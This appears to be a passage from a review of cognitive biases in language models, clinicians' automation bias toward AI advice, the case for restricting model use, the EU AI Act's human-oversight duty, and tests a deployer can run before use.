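| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | −0.101 | +0.037 | −0.064 |

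Compared with no message, a neutral message raised bias magnitude in seven of the eight models, and a biased message raised it in six. In most of the seven, the biased message raised it less than the neutral one did, so the biased content was not responsible for the increase. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased remark makes a model respond more cautiously.

Models also did not adopt the particular bias that the user displayed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a message displaying the bias under test had about the same effect as one displaying a different bias (−0.020 and −0.026, p = 0.79), and the other models gave the same result. Only the planning fallacy increased consistently across models. Weerasekara and colleagues point out that users express it subtly, by mentioning a short timeline, so the model may not detect it.

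The measured increase in bias after a neutral message may reflect only less consistent answers. The study drops the sign of scores computed from single answers, so greater inconsistency alone would raise their magnitude. Average signed scores would help distinguish inconsistency from bias. The paper also describes its score inconsistently, as a ratio between −1 and 1 in the main text and as a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 in an appendix.

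The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers reused each scenario's single neutral message for all nine user biases, so the data contain the same comparison nine times. Counting it once would reduce the t statistic for Llama 3.1 8B from 13.3 to about 4.4, which is still significant, but smaller effects in other models might not be.

This study measured changed answers on vignettes, without a human comparison group and without users who acted on the answers.

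### Decisions by people who use a model

Whether a biased answer leads to a worse decision depends on the person who reads it. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and the clearest figures on it come from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

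| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People in the experiment made worse decisions, and experience only partly protected them. But the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measures trust in supposed AI advice, not the effect of a language model. The 30% error rate is also not an estimate of how often a real product fails.

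In another simulation, with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below its level without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as probable. This figure probably refers to odds, because probability could increase tenfold only if accuracy without advice was 10% or less.

There is less evidence on language models themselves. It suggests that physicians can follow a model's wrong advice but can also fail to benefit from good advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked on up to six written cases each, with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of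 Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and reports signs of overreliance in its own simulation.

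*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is the study that comes closest to connecting a model's bias with a doctor's decision. It reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. When the models' responses were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and further reasoning by the models did not restore it. The study does not show that biased responses made physicians do worse than they would have done unaided.

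A more direct experiment, which none of the studies above ran, would use paired prompts such as the lung cancer vignettes. One group of doctors would read the advice GPT-4 wrote when given survival figures, another would read the advice it wrote when given mortality figures, and the researchers would compare how many in each group recommended surgery.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians were copying a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not (F1 = 0.57, p = 0.81), and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The notes would also look alike if PreA had mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway, so this is weaker evidence than the researchers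 claim when they call it compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. To learn whether physicians would have caught a biased suggestion, the researchers would have needed to know which suggestions were biased.

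## The case for restricting use, and the objections to it

Most calls for caution about biased models rely on a person to check the model's work, so it matters greatly whether people catch biased answers. The best-known calls date from 2023, and none is for a general ban.

### What the critics asked for

Talboy and Fuller (2023) make the most detailed recommendations, in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*. They gave classic problems to ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard in March 2023, then retested both in August and added GPT-4. When first tested, all three models changed their choice in the disease problem when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, though Bard no longer did so in August. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard also answered that days when over 60% of the babies born were boys would be more common at a large hospital than at a small one. GPT-4 chose the small hospital, which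 is correct because small samples vary more.

Some of the other demonstrations are flawed. In one, the models had to say whether 95 was higher or lower than "the percentage of African countries in the United Nations". Talboy and Fuller give the right answer as 100%, because every African country is a member. But the 1974 experiment asked what percentage of the members are African, which is about 28%. On that reading, both ChatGPT models were right to answer "higher", and so was Bard when it gave 28% in August. Talboy and Fuller concede that all three models arguably ignored the anchor, yet they count anchoring among the five biases they demonstrated.

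One problem, on the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, used an incidence of 10%, a test sensitivity of 80% and a correct answer of 7.7%. These figures cannot all be correct, because the probability would be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or 8.2%, even if every healthy woman tested positive. The prompts also told each model to imagine being a human without reference materials, so a model that made a typical human mistake may have been following instructions.

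Talboy and Fuller's recommendations do not depend on every demonstration. They ask organizations to use language models to support decisions but leave the final decision to a person. They hold users accountable for the results, citing a judge who fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting false case history from ChatGPT. They also want regulations to keep models out of high-risk situations that need a human expert, and they want the legal concept of algorithmic bias to cover faulty reasoning as well as discrimination. They consider an industry-wide pause infeasible.

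Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ask for less, writing that the inconsistency they found has implications for critical uses such as diplomacy and medicine, and offering their method as a starting point for work on safety. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, a researcher who, with his student Zhisheng Tang, had tested language models on simple bets wrote that people need to "guide, review and edit" the models' work in tasks such as financial advice. He urged particular caution in high-stakes decisions until researchers find a way to give models a general sense of rationality.

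### Three kinds of restriction

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model to suggest diagnoses. A ban would prevent this however well the model did on tests. A rule limiting models to tested uses would allow it only for the kinds of cases on which the model had done well enough. A rule requiring human review would let the hospital use the model for any case, but a physician would make each decision.

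Talboy and Fuller combine human review for ordinary work with a ban on some high-risk uses, while the article in The Conversation asks for review and caution. All of these restrictions draw on an argument with four premises:

1. Language models make systematic errors on tests.
2. The errors carry over to real tasks.
3. Users will not reliably catch them.
4. The available alternative does better, or the possible harm is too great to accept.

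If the third premise is right and users rarely catch the errors, there is more reason to restrict the model, but human review is also less likely to help.

### Do current models still make systematic errors?

Anchoring is good evidence that they do. All seven recent models that Kraishan tested shifted their answers toward an irrelevant number. The average anchoring score ranged from +0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to +0.20 in the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

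However, the reversed framing effect in the same study suggests that newer models differ from older ones. The wording still changes the decision, so Kraishan calls the familiar list of human biases the wrong checklist for an audit.

An update can also make a model worse. ChatGPT-3.5 solved the mammogram problem in March 2023 and got it wrong in August, although inconsistency in the model's answers could also explain the change. The first premise therefore holds for some biases in some models, and a deployer can find out which only by testing the version it plans to use.

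### Do the errors carry over to real tasks?

Some tests resemble real work. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery far more often when a vignette gave survival figures than when it gave mortality figures, and a physician could easily type either version.

Still, vignettes are artificial. They are short, contain a planted irrelevant feature, and often require a choice from a list. How often a bias affects real decisions depends on how many prompts contain a feature that triggers it, how often that feature changes the answer, and how often the changed answer affects the decision. If 10% of prompts contain a misleading number, the number changes 30% of those answers, and 20% of the changes affect a decision, then the bias affects 0.6% of decisions. Vignette tests estimate only how often the feature changes the answer.

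But a model can also pass a test and fail at a slightly different task, so the artificiality of tests is no reason for confidence. The experiments described in The Conversation used early models such as Google's BERT. One question offered a coin toss in which heads wins a diamond and tails loses a car, and the models chose tails about half the time. They learned to choose well from a small set of examples, but when the researchers replaced the coins with cards or dice, performance fell by more than 25%, though it stayed above chance. BERT is tiny by current standards, but deployers face the same problem when they rely on a test that differs from their own task.

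The second premise has the weakest evidence of the four. This counts against a general ban, which would need evidence about many different tasks. It counts much less against allowing only tested uses, because that policy is a response to the lack of evidence.

### Will users catch the errors?

People who follow automated advice make two kinds of mistakes. They accept wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system did not flag. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the images correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong.

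Training does not fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked on six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

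Similar mistakes have affected patients. The article *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The software was not a language model, and nothing suggests that a cognitive bias caused its errors, but the study shows that physicians can miss a machine's mistake in real practice.

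The main objection is that many experiments give people little reason to check the AI's output. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though these counts are approximate because its subgroups add up to ten studies with automation bias. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker automation bias, and the four studies that found none also tested experts on such tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

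The 44 physicians were experts doing a familiar kind of task, which partly answers the objection, but no patient's health depended on their answers. Physicians in a clinic have more reason to be careful and usually less time.

A cognitive bias may also be harder to spot than the errors in these experiments. A reviewer can catch a wrong drug dose by looking up the right one, but if an anchor has raised a recommended budget share from 40% to 50%, the 50% still looks reasonable. The reviewer has usually read the same misleading number, and the model's answer can act as a second anchor. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so they may be especially likely to defer on judgments that have no known answer.

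### People are biased too

A hospital that rejects a model still relies on human judgment. GPT-4 showed a larger framing gap than physicians in the lung cancer vignette but calculated probabilities much better than physicians usually do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who worked without it. If physicians misdiagnose 12 patients in 100 and a model misdiagnoses 8, rejecting the model results in four more misdiagnoses per 100 patients, which is worse for patients unless the model's mistakes are more dangerous.

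Talboy and Fuller reply that people can guard against their errors by stopping to think, gathering more evidence, asking an expert or declining to judge, and that language models cannot. This argument was stronger in 2023, since models that work as agents can now search for information and check it with other tools. But a model with these abilities may not use them when an irrelevant number has influenced its answer.

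The second half of the premise is that some harms are too great to risk even if a model does better on average. This is reasonable when a mistake is irreversible and a good alternative exists. It is weaker when the alternative is an overworked physician or no advice at all, because withholding a useful tool can also cause irreversible harm.

### The same error across many users

Average error rates don't show whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same kind of case, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 50 will get it wrong, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 95% chance that none gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all do. The expected number of errors is 50 in both cases, but the shared model can produce a much larger disaster.

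A similar calculation applies to estimates. If n estimates have errors with a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then the standard deviation of the average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 100 estimates each have a standard deviation of 20 points and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average's standard deviation is about 9 points, and with a correlation of 1 it is still 20.

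However, people's errors do not fully cancel either. The formula describes how estimates scatter, but a cognitive bias also shifts their average. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, adding more people to each group would not have closed the gap between the two median estimates. People's biases cancel only to the extent that people differ or have seen different anchors, and users of one model may also give it different anchors.

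People do seem to differ more than repeated runs of one model. In the disease problem, 28% of those who read about lives saved still chose the risky programme. In the survey by Bini and colleagues, GPT-4 made the same pair of choices in all 100 runs of a similar question about money. A committee of people would probably include someone who disagreed, which might lead the others to notice the effect of the wording.

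A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. Kraishan tested seven models from four developers, yet all seven leaned the same way on five of the six biases. This is indirect evidence, because two models can lean the same way on average and still make their mistakes on different cases. To measure the risk, researchers would have to give many models and many people the same cases and calculate how often they make mistakes on the same ones.

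One advantage of shared errors is that a developer who finds such an error can correct it for every user at once, which nobody can do for the habits of thousands of physicians.

### Human review as a remedy

The results from Dratsch and colleagues can be used to estimate when review helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the very experienced radiologists' accuracy as 82.3% when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. If a share q of the suggestions is wrong, accepting every suggestion gives an accuracy of 1 − q, while review by these radiologists gives

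0.823 × (1 − q) + 0.455 × q.

Review is better only if q is greater than about 28%. The threshold is 43% for the moderately experienced radiologists and 51% for the inexperienced ones. Below these levels, reviewers lose more by rejecting good suggestions than they gain by catching bad ones. The thresholds are rough because the calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that reviewers would be just as trusting at any error rate. They still show that adding a person does not automatically make a system more accurate.

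Better review procedures may help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less heavily on AI when asked to decide before seeing its recommendation, which reduced over-reliance. Explanations from the system can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Deciding first should keep the model's answer from anchoring the reviewer. It does not protect against a misleading number in the case itself, and it gives up much of the time a model might save. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, there was little time saving to give up. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports averages of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that was not significant.

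Another option is to tell reviewers which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

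The result is encouraging, but the trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The ratings also came from three other language models. These models could flag an error the researchers had planted in ChatGPT's advice, but they might share ChatGPT's own biases, and the light would then be green for a biased answer.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 14(4)(b) also requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of the possible tendency to rely too much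 on its output, which it calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
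|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before the new date will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. Orrick treats systems for public authorities separately.

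Being aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. Wrong suggestions lowered the 44 physicians' scores even though they had taken 20 hours of training in AI. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty will be hard to enforce. Even a well-designed warning can fail if a hospital gives physicians 30 seconds per case. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic institute ZEW, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

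Article 14 also addresses the overseer's bias more directly than the model's. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, so a provider would arguably have to tell them that its system was prone to anchoring, but it could do so only if someone had tested for it.

### What a deployer can test before use

A company or hospital can run such tests itself, preferably on cases from its own work. Earlier studies suggest five checks:

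1. **Each bias in both directions.** Kraishan recommends auditing a model bias by bias and recording the direction of each shift, so that a reversed bias does not pass for resistance.
2. **Reworded prompts.** Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each task. The experiment with coins, cards and dice suggests changing the setting of a question as well as its wording.
3. **Swapped order.** Koo and colleagues had models judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Huang's work on yes-or-no questions shows why a tester should also replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.
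4. **Repeated runs.** Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi asked each question ten times, in new conversations and at the default settings.
5. **A human baseline.** Koo and colleagues gave crowdworkers the same kind of comparisons as the models. A hospital would need its own physicians to answer the same cases, without seeing the model's answers.

Testing one bias with 40 cases, control and treatment versions, two orders, three wordings and ten runs takes 40 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 4,800 calls. Only the 40 cases count as independent evidence, so a deployer with a limited budget should cut the number of runs before the number of cases. Kraishan also fixed the set of vignettes before making any calls, which keeps a tester from dropping inconvenient ones later.

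A human baseline needs more than one expert. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes software that decides whether an application built on a language model is ready for release. Two people judged 60 test cases without knowing the software's verdicts. They agreed on 83.3% of the cases, but because they gave one verdict much more often than the other, they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. The software had passed 40 of the 60 cases. One person agreed with it on 66.7% of the 60, and the other on 63.3%. Someone who passed every case without reading it would also have agreed with the software 66.7% of the time.

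Kraishan warns that a provider can change a model without changing its name, so a model that passes these checks still has to be retested from time to time, even if the deployer has changed nothing.
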